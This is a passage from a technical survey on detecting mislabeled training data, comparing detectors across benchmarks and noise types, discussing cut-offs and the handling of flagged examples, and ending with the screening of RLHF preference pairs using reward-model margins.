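| Neighbour vote | 96.8 / 88.1 | 89.6 / 72.3 | 80.1 / 49.8 | 88.4 / 77.0 |
| TracIn | 97.0 / 90.8 | 95.8 / 71.5 | 90.6 / 61.8 | 91.4 / 77.4 |
| Confident learning | 76.5 / 73.2 | 96.4 / 75.3 | 85.0 / 57.6 | 88.1 / 74.4 |
| SEMD | 97.1 / 89.8 | 96.9 / 85.1 | 90.2 / 58.0 | 86.6 / 73.9 |
| Flagging everything | 75.0 / 75.0 | 46.2 / 46.2 | 18.2 / 18.2 | 29.4 / 57.3 |
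| Flagging 95% of wrong and 5% of right labels | 95.8 / 95.8 | 91.9 / 91.9 | 79.2 / 79.2 | 86.8 / 93.9 |

The share of wrong labels differs between columns, so comparing detectors within a column is safer than comparing one detector across columns. The screen in the last row is equally good at every noise rate, yet its F1 drops from 95.8% to 79.2% as wrong labels become rarer. The neighbour vote's scores on CIFAR-10 change in almost the same way, so they are little evidence that some kinds of error are harder for it to detect than others.

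SEMD looks slightly better in this table than it should because it combined predictions for several altered copies of each picture. The neighbour vote did this too, but the other detectors did not. When TracIn also used altered copies, it beat SEMD in six of the eight settings. However, SEMD took 2 hours of computation, compared with 10 for TracIn and 40 for confident learning.

The second benchmark, by George and colleagues, covers 19 text and tabular datasets with between 1,900 and 200,000 examples each. It compares ten detectors, including AUM, TracIn, the loss and confident learning, each with a linear model and with boosted trees, which required training about three million models. It excludes deliberate errors. Neither benchmark includes signed entropy or the label-swap test, which both date from 2026.

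### Random errors

Four of the five image detectors had an F1 of at least 95% on CIFAR-10 with 60% random errors. These errors are easy to find because the wrong label is usually for a class that looks nothing like the picture. They are also spread thinly across the other classes. At the same error rate in CIFAR-100, about 300 of the 500 training pictures in each class get a wrong label, but any particular wrong label appears on only about three of them.

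Confident learning did about as badly as flagging everything. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned networks overfitted the wrong labels. Holding out the pictures being checked does not prevent this, since each network still memorises the wrong labels in its own training data and then predicts poorly on new pictures. SEMD applies the same rule to a linear classifier, which is much less able to memorise, and its F1 on CIFAR-10 was 97.1%. Altered copies raised confident learning's F1 by only 1.4 points, so they explain little of the difference, and the choice of model mattered more here than the choice of score.

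### Errors that all go to one class

In the second column of results, all the mislabeled pictures in a class have the same wrong label, which Srikanth and colleagues chose at random. With 30% noise in CIFAR-100, about 150 pictures of each class share a wrong label, compared with three under random noise. That is enough for a network to learn that such pictures may have either label, which weakens the contradiction that detectors rely on. SEMD's F1 was 85.1%, and the other detectors scored between 69 and 75%.

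In newer work, Li and colleagues found their label-swap test more accurate than confident learning for this kind of noise. AUM still ranks the labels reasonably well, but Pleiss and colleagues found that its threshold samples set the cut-off too low.

### Confusions between similar classes

Srikanth and colleagues imitated confusions such as mistaking a crocodile for an alligator by training a network on clean labels, then changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that the network rated most likely. All the detectors did poorly on these errors in CIFAR-100, where the best F1 was 61.8%. The wrong label almost fits the picture, so its margin is close to zero, as is usual for examples near a class boundary.

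Zero-shot CLIP did worst, at 32.8%. It has to distinguish similar animals using only their captions. Whenever it confuses two of them, it probably flags a correct label, because 90% of the labels are correct.

As Srikanth and colleagues increased the share of these errors, SEMD remained the best detector up to 40%, but zero-shot CLIP matched it at 50% and was far better at 60%. At 60%, most crocodiles may be labelled "alligator", so a classifier trained on the labels learns the wrong name. Zero-shot CLIP is unaffected because it does not use the labels.

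In *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) also found similar classes harder to separate. They tested their own detector on data from WorldCereal, a crop-mapping system funded by the European Space Agency. Each example is a place with a crop label, and a pretrained network turns a year of satellite and weather data for that place into a vector. The detector divides the map into cells and, within each cell, measures how far an example's vector lies from the average vector for its label and from its nearest neighbours with that label.

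Shah and colleagues changed labels in five regions, either to a random crop or to one that also grows in the same cell. The average AUROC was 0.79 for random crops and 0.72 for crops from the same cell. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend directly on the share of wrong labels, so the two averages are easier to compare. The largest drop was in South-Eastern Asia, from 0.84 to 0.66. In Eastern Africa, the AUROC was about 0.66 for both kinds of error, possibly because small farms there grow several crops together.

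Comparing examples with the same label was essential. Two standard outlier detectors that ignored the labels had an AUROC of 0.50 on the same vectors. This is unsurprising, because a barley field labelled "wheat" looks unusual only next to other fields labelled "wheat". But comparing each field with all others of the same label, regardless of location, lowered the AUROC for random errors from 0.79 to 0.66, because wheat grown in different climates looks different in satellite images.

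### Errors made by people

SEMD came first or second in every test with artificial errors. On human errors, it came fourth of five on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that SEMD's predictions are more like the annotator's than the other detectors' are. If both the annotator and the model mistake a blurred picture of a cat for a dog, the model's prediction matches the wrong label and SEMD misses the error.

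TracIn did best on CIFAR-10, with an F1 of 91.4%. On CIFAR-100, all five detectors were within four points of each other, and zero-shot CLIP was narrowly the best at 77.9%. Signed entropy has since reached 81.4% on human labels for CIFAR-100, but only in the paper that introduced it.

A screen is harder to judge on real data when nobody knows which labels are wrong. Srikanth and colleagues ran SEMD on 224,316 chest X-rays, which software had labelled from doctors' reports, and on 86,599 satellite images of sites that emit methane, labelled from public records that were sometimes out of date. They could only measure whether a classifier improved after they removed the flagged labels. With 5% of the data, the AUROC rose by 3.3 points for enlarged hearts and 6.1 points for landfills, but fell by 0.5 points for fluid in the lungs. With the full datasets, it changed little.

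In Shah and colleagues' study, an annotator checked some of the detector's flags on real crop labels against satellite photographs. The annotator found no clearly mistaken flags, but could not decide about 18 to 63% of the flagged points, depending on the crop and how strongly the detector had flagged them. The detector uses how a field changes over the year, which the photographs do not show.

### Labels produced by rules

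Hand-written labelling rules can make far more errors in one class than in another. In a set of YouTube comments that George and colleagues used, the rules mislabelled 22% of the comments in one class but 4% in the other. A model can learn a faulty rule as easily as a real difference between the classes.

To test the detectors on such labels, George and colleagues corrected the 10% of labels that each detector rated least reliable, then trained a new model. On most datasets, this worked better than correcting the same number of labels at random. AGRA was the most consistent detector. It compares the change that an example would make to the model with the average change from a batch of other examples, and treats the label as unreliable if the two changes point in different directions. AUM also showed promise with both linear models and boosted trees. However, the detectors' results overlapped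 so much that George and colleagues do not name one as clearly the best.

They then compared errors from rules with random errors on the same datasets by removing the suspicious examples and retraining. Cleaning usually worked less well on the errors from rules. The amount of noise may partly explain this. George and colleagues gave 30% of the examples a random label, but with two classes, half of those labels are correct by chance, which leaves 15% of the examples mislabeled. In the 15 datasets with two classes, the rules mislabeled about 21% of the examples on average.

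George and colleagues found no clear correlation between a detector's performance on random errors and its performance on errors from labelling rules, so a detector that did well on random errors could do badly on errors from rules. Many of the published comparisons use only random errors, which makes them a poor guide for choosing a screen for data labelled with rules.

### A mistake repeated across a dataset

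In the document benchmark that Larson and Leach audited, the same mistakes recur throughout the dataset. The original release did not define its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach first wrote definitions. Seven student volunteers then checked the pages in batches of 1,000, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers agreed substantially but not perfectly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74), so some of their verdicts are debatable.

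About 10.5% of the 400,000 labels were wrong, and pages with the same wrong label often belonged to the same class. Among the pages that received a better label, 87% of those originally labelled "invoice" were budgets and 92% of those originally labelled "scientific publication" were news articles.

A model trained on systematically wrong labels learns the mistake as a rule. Suppose 80% of the memos with a certain layout are labelled "letter". The model gives any such memo an 80% probability of being a letter. The wrong label "letter" has a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.4, and the correct label "memo" has a margin of −1.4, so a margin-based screen flags the correct labels. Held-out predictions do not help, because the same mistake occurs in every part of the data.

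Only about 12% of memos in the whole dataset are labelled "letter". If these errors were spread evenly, correctly labelled memos would outnumber them in each kind of page. The poor results below suggest that the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of page.

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven models that had learned from the original training labels. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the test labels to be wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0%, depending on the model. The table shows how well it and two simpler rules found the wrong labels:

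| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 40–57% | 11–23% |
| Flag every page where the prediction differs from the label | 38–53% | 24–38% |
| Check the 4,719 most suspicious pages | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Check 4,719 random pages | 12% | 12% |

There are 4,719 wrong or doubtful labels, so a perfect ranking would find all of them in the third row. The actual rankings were about three times better than chance but missed at least 60% of the errors. Among letters, where 31% of the test labels were wrong, confident learning found 12% of the errors.

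The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the smallest share of the errors, at 10.5%. George and colleagues found that detectors tend to work better on datasets where the underlying model classifies well. But accuracy here meant agreement with the faulty labels, which a model can increase by learning the mistakes. LayoutLMv3 ranked the pages about as well as the other models did. It found fewer errors with confident learning mainly because it flagged only 2.2% of the pages.

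Repeated pages do not seem to explain the low recall, although 35% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data. Specifications have the highest share of such pages, at 82%, and the second-highest recall, at 36%, while emails have a share of only 7% and the lowest recall, at 5%. Larson and Leach expect AUM to fail on this dataset for the same reason as confident learning, but they did not test it.

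### A source with wrong labels throughout

WorldCereal combines labels from many sources, any of which might use the wrong list of crop names. To simulate this error, Shah and colleagues changed every label from a single source. Their detector's AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than chance.

Suppose one survey provides 100 barley fields in a cell and labels all of them "wheat". The average "wheat" field in that cell is then a barley field, so the 100 mislabelled fields lie as close to it as correctly labelled fields would. If a second survey adds 20 real wheat fields, those 20 look like the errors. The detector excludes the most distant examples from its average to prevent a few errors from distorting it, but here that would exclude the real wheat.

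A better network would not solve this problem, because the labels are consistent with each other. Shah and colleagues propose combining the scores of all the examples from a source to reveal datasets that are wrong as a whole, but their tests with artificial errors cover only the scores of individual examples. Someone who knows where each label came from can also check a small sample from every source by hand.

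### Matching the score to the error

The best detection method depends on which labeling errors are likely, and checking a sample from each class and source by hand is a good way to find out.

| Suspected error | Scores that can find it | Scores that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors spread over many classes | Neighbour vote, TracIn, AUM, or confident learning on fixed features | Confident learning with fully fine-tuned networks when most labels are wrong; the loss of a model that has fitted the labels |
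| One class often labelled as one other class | Confident learning on fixed features; the label-swap test | AUM with threshold samples, from about 30% wrong labels |
| Occasional confusion of similar classes | TracIn or confident learning, less reliably with many classes | Zero-shot comparison with class names |
| Scattered human mistakes | TracIn did best with ten classes; most scores were about equal with 100 | Any score from a model that finds the same examples confusing |
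| Errors from labelling rules | AGRA most consistently, but the best score varies by dataset | Any score chosen only for its results on random errors |
| The same mistake throughout the data | Human review with written definitions; possibly a model that never trained on these labels | Most scores learned from the same labels, including the loss, AUM, confident learning and the neighbour vote |
| A whole source with wrong labels | Comparison between sources; a hand-checked sample from each source | Distances to examples from the same source |

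## Setting the cut-off and acting on the flags

A score only ranks the examples, so someone still has to decide how many to flag and what to do with the flagged ones. Both decisions depend on how many labels are wrong, which is usually unknown.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a screen flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. It flags 450 of the 500 wrong labels and 475 of the 9,500 right ones, so the precision of its 925 flags is 49%. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the same screen would flag 90 wrong labels and 495 right ones, and its precision would fall to 15%.

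It is tempting to read the share of flagged examples as an estimate of the error rate. Here that share is 9.25%, almost twice the true rate. To see why, let ρ be the true error rate, R the recall and P the precision. The wrong labels that the screen flags make up ρR of the dataset. They also make up a share P of the flags. As Li and colleagues note, it follows that

flagged share = ρR / P.

In the example, the flagged share is 5% × 0.90 / 0.486, or 9.25%. The flagged share equals the error rate only if recall and precision are equal, which happens when the screen misses as many wrong labels as it flags correct ones. If precision is higher than recall, the flagged share is a lower bound on the error rate.

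The share of labels that the label-swap test flags on a fitted model is usually a lower bound on the share that are wrong. On CIFAR-100N, where 41.3% of labels are wrong, a recall of 45% and a precision of 96% imply a flagged share of 19.4%, and Li and colleagues measured 19.2%. Early in training, the test can instead flag more labels than are wrong. After two epochs, it flagged 9 to 10% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, mostly because the networks had not yet learned those pictures.

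A method can also estimate the error rate well while flagging many correct labels. In a set of food photographs with labels from web searches, 19.2% of the labels were wrong and confident learning flagged 19.8%. Only 46% of the flagged labels were wrong, so it missed more than half of the errors.

### Ways to choose a cut-off

A fixed score, such as a margin of zero, is the simplest cut-off. But most scores have an arbitrary scale, and George and colleagues point out that the right value depends on the detector and on the amount and structure of the noise. The threshold samples used with AUM provide a measured cut-off, but it works only if real errors have scores similar to those of the threshold samples.

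One could instead try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the best model on validation data. George and colleagues did this with cut-offs that removed between 0 and 90% of the training examples. When the validation labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, the best-scoring cut-off was usually the one that removed nothing, because a model that repeats those errors scores well on labels that contain them. With clean validation labels, filtering improved the final model most of the time. They add that using clean examples only to choose a cut-off seems wasteful when one could also train on them.

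A fixed number of flags works well when reviewing time is limited. If a person has time to check 500 labels, the 500 most suspicious are a sensible choice at any noise rate. However, the number of flags then doesn't indicate how many labels are wrong, and the same is true of a fixed percentage. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, used an outlier detector that requires the user to set the share of the data to flag. They had no trusted labels to guide that choice, so they reported results for five values between 1% and 20%.

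The last option is to estimate the noise rate and flag that many examples. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) does this for two classes. To estimate the share of positives that are labelled "negative", it takes the examples that a model confidently classifies as positive and calculates the share of them that have that label.

Confident learning extends this kind of counting to many classes. Suppose 1,000 pictures have the label "fox". The method confidently counts 720 of them as foxes, 60 as dogs and 20 as wolves, and leaves 200 uncounted. Scaling the counts up to 1,000 gives 900 foxes, 75 dogs and 25 wolves, so it estimates that 100 labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues describe two ways to choose which 100 to flag:

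- Pruning by class takes the 100 pictures with the lowest predicted probability of "fox".
- Pruning by noise rate takes the 75 pictures for which the probability of "dog" exceeds that of "fox" by the most, and the 25 for which "wolf" does.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels spread unevenly over all the classes, pruning by class had a recall of 96% and a precision of 64%. Flagging only the images that both rules selected lowered recall to 93% and raised precision to 67%. The identity above implies that pruning by class flagged about 30% of the images, so its estimate of the noise rate was about 1.5 times the true rate.

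### Cut-offs for each class

A single cut-off works badly if correctly labelled examples tend to score lower in some classes than in others. A spam filter trained on few spam messages might give correctly labelled spam an average probability of 0.60 for its label, and correctly labelled legitimate messages 0.95. A cut-off of 0.65 would then probably flag most of the spam and hardly any legitimate messages, even if labels were wrong equally often in both classes.

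Flagging the same share of every class avoids this, but assumes that the classes have equal error rates. In the tobacco documents, 1.5% of résumé labels and 31% of letter labels were wrong. A screen that flagged 10% of each class could find at most a third of the wrong letter labels, and at least 85% of the résumés it flagged would be correctly labelled. *CARE* (2026), a paper on data with many rare classes, also argues against assuming a uniform noise rate, because rare classes tend to have more errors.

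A separate estimate for each class, as in confident learning, allows for both differences but becomes unreliable for classes with few examples. In the benchmark by George and colleagues, keeping the same share of each class made little difference to the final models on most datasets. On the rest, it made some models slightly better and others slightly worse.

### Calibrating the probabilities

Another remedy is to calibrate the model first, so that, for example, 70% of the messages it rates 70% likely to be spam really are spam. Two common methods use held-out examples to learn a correction for the probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.

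Calibration can correct the order in which a screen ranks suspicious labels. Suppose a model gives two spam messages a 40% probability of being spam, although 70% of messages with that score are spam. One message is labelled "spam" and the other "legitimate". The correct label has a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.60, so the screen ranks the correct label as more suspicious. After calibration, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the wrong label ranks as more suspicious. With two classes and a single model, calibration can change the order of two examples only if their labels differ.

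*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tested calibration on 19 datasets labelled by rules, with four detectors: AUM, confident learning, the loss and a vote among models. The researchers calibrated a linear model, removed the examples with the lowest scores and trained a new classifier on the rest. Calibration significantly lowered the classifier's test loss for all four detectors. The detectors had been removing examples of the rarer classes faster than other examples, and calibration made the rates about the same. A simpler adjustment that only equalised the average probabilities of the classes had little effect.

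In one of the datasets, about 90% of the text messages were legitimate. Without calibration, the five messages that AUM ranked as most suspicious were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top-ranked messages included two spam messages mislabelled as legitimate.

Calibration began to help with a few dozen clean examples, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration set contained wrong labels, calibration made the results worse about as often as it improved them, so the paper's claim that calibration consistently helps regardless of noise is too strong. The main experiments measured the final classifier's performance, so they do not show directly how much calibration changed the precision or recall of the flags.

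### What to do with flagged examples

The 925 flags from the first example show how much the choice of action matters:

| Action | Examples left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) |
| A person corrects every flagged error | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) |
| Delete all flagged examples | 9,075 | 50 (0.6%) |
| Give flagged examples half weight | 10,000 | 500, with 2.9% of the total weight |
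| Relabel automatically, always with the true class for wrong labels | 10,000 | 525 (5.3%) |
| Relabel automatically, with the true class for 73% of wrong labels | 10,000 | about 650 (6.5%) |

Automatic relabelling leaves more errors than doing nothing because it makes 475 correct labels wrong. Relabelling reduces the number of errors only when precision is above 1/(1 + q), where q is the share of proposed corrections for wrong labels that are right. That threshold is 50% for q = 1 and 58% for q = 0.73. Li and colleagues found a median q of 0.73 for the label-swap test across 19 sets of noisy labels, with a range of 0.39 to 0.93.

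Human review gives the best result in the table, but that result depends on reviewers making no mistakes and requires 925 checks. As with checking support vectors, the number of checks can grow much faster than the number of errors found. Precision also depends on what counts as an error. When people reviewed 500 ImageNet pictures flagged by confident learning, 58% had a real problem, but Northcutt and colleagues include pictures with several objects and overlapping classes in that figure.

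Deleting flagged examples requires no reviewer, and losing some correctly labeled ones does little harm if enough similar examples remain. But deletion can change the balance of the classes. If only 80% of foxes have the label "fox", removing every mislabeled example removes a fifth of the foxes. Northcutt and colleagues compensate by giving each remaining fox a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in training.

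One can also discard only the label and keep the picture as unlabelled data. George and colleagues favour this over deletion when the pictures are sound, because it preserves the range of examples, though it still loses the correct labels among the flagged examples. Down-weighting the flagged examples keeps some of the information in those labels and avoids treating examples on either side of the cut-off completely differently.

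### Retraining without the flagged examples

To test deletion, Li and colleagues screened the whole training set with the label-swap test, removed the flagged examples and retrained the network with the same recipe and random seed. As a control, they removed the same number of random examples. Over 22 combinations of noisy labels and networks, removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Removing random examples changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain comes from which examples they removed.

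The table shows some of the results for ViT-S. The last column gives the accuracy after instead removing the pictures that confident learning flagged. In the first row, each picture has the label given by one randomly chosen annotator.

| Labels | Wrong | All data | Random removal | Label-swap flags removed | Confident learning flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.1% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
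| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 18.4% | 80.3% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 60.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 94.7% | 94.0% |

Large gains on the noisiest labels raised the average gain to 11.6 points, well above the median of about 5.5. Gains were 28 to 47 points with 60% symmetric noise, but only 0.3 to 1.7 points with 5 to 9% wrong labels. The original networks had also trained well past their best test accuracy, so stopping earlier might have achieved part of the gain without any screening for wrong labels.

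The comparison with confident learning suggests that recall matters more than precision when people made the labelling errors and each class has many examples. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning deleted correct labels amounting to about 5% of the training set, compared with 1% for the label-swap test. It still gave the better network because it also removed more wrong labels. On the original, nearly clean labels, the label-swap test removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

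Gains were smaller on the original ImageNet labels, where Northcutt and colleagues found that removing flagged pictures improved accuracy moderately and worked better than removing random ones. Their larger gain on Amazon reviews, from 84.4% to about 90.2% after 50 epochs, is weaker evidence because they made the training data noisier by filling about a quarter of it with reviews that their own methods had already flagged.

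### When deletion does not help

The Google Play study is the clearest counterexample. Its 870,514 apps are labelled "removed" if they disappeared from the store between two observations and "stable" otherwise. The aim is to predict which apps break the store's rules, but some developers withdraw harmless apps, and some spam apps have not been caught yet. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues flagged apps with an outlier detector, a neighbour vote and a classifier's predictions. Deleting the flagged apps never improved the model, whether they deleted those flagged by one method, by any of the three or by all three (7,598 apps). The model got worse as they deleted more apps.

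The flags were still informative. Among removed apps that two malware scanners also judged malicious, flagged apps appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest criterion. A likely explanation for the failure is that the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. If a developer withdrew a harmless app, a model that correctly predicts that the app broke no rules is scored as wrong.

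Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also trained a model on only the apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUROC on the test data was 0.25, far below chance, which means the labels of these apps follow the opposite pattern to the rest. But one of the detectors selects apps whose labels contradict a classifier's predictions, so unusual apps with correct labels could produce the same result.

### The cost to rare classes and unusual examples

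Most of the detectors George and colleagues tested made the training data less balanced, because they removed a larger share of the rarer classes. A correct label in a rare class can easily look wrong, as with the photograph of an uncommon dog breed.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage to a rare class. Suppose a class has 50 of 10,000 examples and a screen deletes 20 of them, all correctly labelled, which is 40% of the class but only 0.2% of the dataset. Even if the model gets every test example of that class wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, and removing errors from the larger classes could easily offset that.

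Unusual examples within a common class are harder to protect because no label identifies them. In CIFAR-10H, 62% of the wrong labels are on difficult pictures, those for which fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. Since only about 5% of all labels are wrong, roughly three quarters of the labels on difficult pictures are right. Deleting every difficult picture would remove many errors, but also most of what a model could learn from such pictures. The label-swap test did not solve the problem either, since with ViT-S it found only 11 to 18% of the wrong labels on difficult pictures and 39% on the others.

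There is less direct evidence of how much deletion harms predictions for rare groups. George and colleagues measured class balance and overall test loss, and only speculated that errors in the rare classes matter more. Until better evidence exists, it is safer to have a person review flagged examples in small classes and to delete automatically only where many similar examples remain.

### A checking routine

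Before acting on the flags, one can measure how well a screen works on the data at hand:

1. **Prepare a clean test set.** People check the labels of a random sample, with extra examples from the rare classes. Nobody uses these examples to train the model or choose the cut-off.
2. **Plant known errors.** Change perhaps 200 training labels that people have confirmed, imitating the mistakes that are likely in this dataset, and run the whole screen again. If it flags 150 of them, its recall on such errors is about 75%, give or take 6 points. Afterwards, restore the original labels.
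3. **Review flagged and unflagged examples.** Draw a random sample from each group, mix the two and have people check the labels without knowing which examples the screen flagged.
4. **Retrain and compare.** Train one model on all the data, one without the flagged examples and one without the same number of random examples from each class. Repeat this with several random seeds and compare the accuracy for each class on the clean test set.

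The planted errors in step 2 need to resemble the real ones, because a screen that is good at finding randomly flipped labels may still miss errors caused by labelling rules. Recall on accidental errors is also a poor measure of protection against an attacker, who can choose errors that the screen misses.

Step 3 provides a check on real errors, but the unflagged sample has to be large. In the first example, 50 wrong labels remain among 9,075 unflagged ones. A sample of 200 would contain none of them about a third of the time. Even if such a sample contains no errors, the error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 136 wrong labels, and the recall as low as 77%. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 11 errors on average, enough for a rough estimate.

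The control in step 4 removes random examples from each class separately so that it changes the class balance in the same way as the screen. If the model trained without the flagged examples is better overall but worse on a rare class, one can restore that class's flagged examples and have a person check them.

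## Screening preference pairs with a reward model

Chatbot developers tune their language models on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which produces a preference pair. A label flip records the worse response as the preferred one. Class averages and class probabilities help little here, because the same response can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. Screening preference pairs requires a model that compares responses, and most developers already have a reward model that does this.

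### The Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a language model with a last layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high rewards. Annotators never assign these rewards. Training infers them from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(m), with m = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

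Here y_c is the response labelled as preferred, y_r is the other one, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic function. The difference m is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, people would choose each response equally often. At a margin of 2, 88% of people would choose y_c, and at −3, 5% would.

Training minimises the average of −ln σ(m). As with any two-class label, sorting by this loss or by the margin gives the same order.

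### Preference pairs and support vectors

The last layer of a reward model is linear, so r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is the feature vector that the earlier layers compute. The margin is then w·d, where d is the preferred response's feature vector minus the other response's. If the two vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then d = (2, −1). A flipped label swaps the responses and reverses d to (−2, 1). The reward model is therefore a linear classifier of difference vectors, and a flipped pair lies on the wrong side of its boundary.

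The ranking SVM applies the hinge loss to these differences and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − w·d_i).

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims trained search engines on users' clicks instead of experts' judgments, aiming to misorder as few pairs of results as possible. The 17 points of the first SVM example can also be read as pairs. Multiplying each position by its label gives eight differences of +3, eight of +1 and one of −2. With C = 1, the solution is again w = 1. The flipped pair has a slack of 3 and the maximum weight, and the other sixteen have no slack.

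With the Bradley-Terry loss and the same penalty on ‖w‖, the weight of each pair in w is C·σ(−m), which is 0.95C at a margin of −3 and 0.05C at +3. This weight is never zero, so every pair is a support vector, and checking the support vectors would mean checking the whole dataset. The studies of preference data described below use margins, losses or similarity between responses to find flipped labels, rather than support vectors.

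### How much a negative margin reveals

Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped at random, and that a reward model trained on separate, clean pairs gives the true share of people who prefer each response. For a pair with a margin of −3, 95.3% of people prefer the response that the label rejects. There are two ways to get such a label:

- Someone held the majority preference and a flip reversed it, with probability 0.10 × 0.953 = 0.095.
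- Someone held the minority preference and the label records it correctly, with probability 0.90 × 0.047 = 0.043.

The probability of a flip is therefore 0.095/(0.095 + 0.043), or about 0.69. At a margin of −0.1, the two numbers are 0.10 × 0.525 and 0.90 × 0.475, so the probability of a flip is about 0.11, just above the base rate of 0.10.

In general, with a flip rate ε, the odds that a label is flipped are e^(−m) · ε/(1 − ε). The table gives the corresponding probabilities:

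| Reward margin | 1% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4% |
| −0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 27% |
| −1 | 2.7% | 23% | 48% |
| −3 | 17% | 69% | 87% |
| −5 | 60% | 94% | 98% |

At a flip rate of 10%, the margin must be below −2.2 before a flip is more likely than not. A small negative margin is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a cut-off at zero can produce many false alarms. If people were split 60 to 40 on every pair, 40% of the labels would have negative margins even with no flips.

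### Disagreement and error

In the example with a margin of −3, 31% of the suspicious labels are honest minority preferences. Deleting or flipping them would remove real opinions from the data and make people look more unanimous than they are.

Annotators often disagree about preference pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, cite agreement rates of about 60 to 70%. Much of the research uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of its pairs, and infers that 10 to 15% of the labels are noise. The agreement rate alone does not imply this, because each person would have to be wrong about 25% of the time if all the disagreement came from independent errors, while there might be no errors at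 all if it came from real differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which Wu cites, found disagreements with systematic causes in over 30% of examples.

Collecting more labels for a pair only partly helps to separate labeling errors from real disagreement. If 70% of annotators choose response A, the true split may be 70 to 30 with no errors, or 75 to 25 with 10% of labels flipped. Errors are easier to identify in pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other offers an address. If several annotators label such a pair and only one prefers the address, that label is probably a mistake.

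Asking annotators to justify their choices is not a reliable check either. Wu had 50 people choose one response from each pair, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of the swaps, they praised details of the response they had rejected. The page showed one response at a time, so annotators who can see both might notice more often.

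### Preference strength from ten reward models

A single reward model's margins depend partly on chance factors, such as the order of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore trained ten reward models from the language model Llama-2-7B, using the same pairs in a different random order each time. They call a pair's average margin over the ten models its preference strength.

In one HH-RLHF pair, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The response "That's a tough one" is labeled as preferred over a paragraph of advice, and the pair's preference strength is −5.86. In another pair, the two responses are similar questions about a running routine, and the strength is 0.003. A third pair, which includes a refusal to give a singer's address, has a strength of 9.16.

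Even though the models had trained on the labels, about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative strength, compared with about 15% in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which uses the same method, attributes this to the correct labels outnumbering the incorrect ones, which keeps the models from fitting the incorrect ones too closely.

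To test the score, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the held-out validation pairs. They sorted these pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54% in the group closest to zero and 96% in the highest. The score is therefore informative at both extremes. Near zero, agreement is close to chance, as expected if the responses are about equally good.

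### Flipping, smoothing and removing

Wang and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. After the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest 20%, those pairs were about as useful for training as normal ones.

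This result doesn't prove that most of the labels were wrong, because the reasoning is partly circular. The lowest 20% are the pairs whose labels most contradict the ten models. Flipping those labels makes them agree with the models, so a new model trained on them should make similar predictions. The same would happen in a dataset with no errors, where the lowest group would consist of honest minority preferences.

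Label smoothing is a milder treatment. It replaces the loss with −[(1 − α) ln σ(m) + α ln σ(−m)], which is lowest at a margin of m = ln((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.2 the minimum is at about 1.4, and larger margins increase the loss. With α = 1 the label is fully flipped. Wang and colleagues applied α = 0.05, α = 0.2 and full flipping to the lowest 10% of the data. In all three cases, validation accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training and stayed stable.

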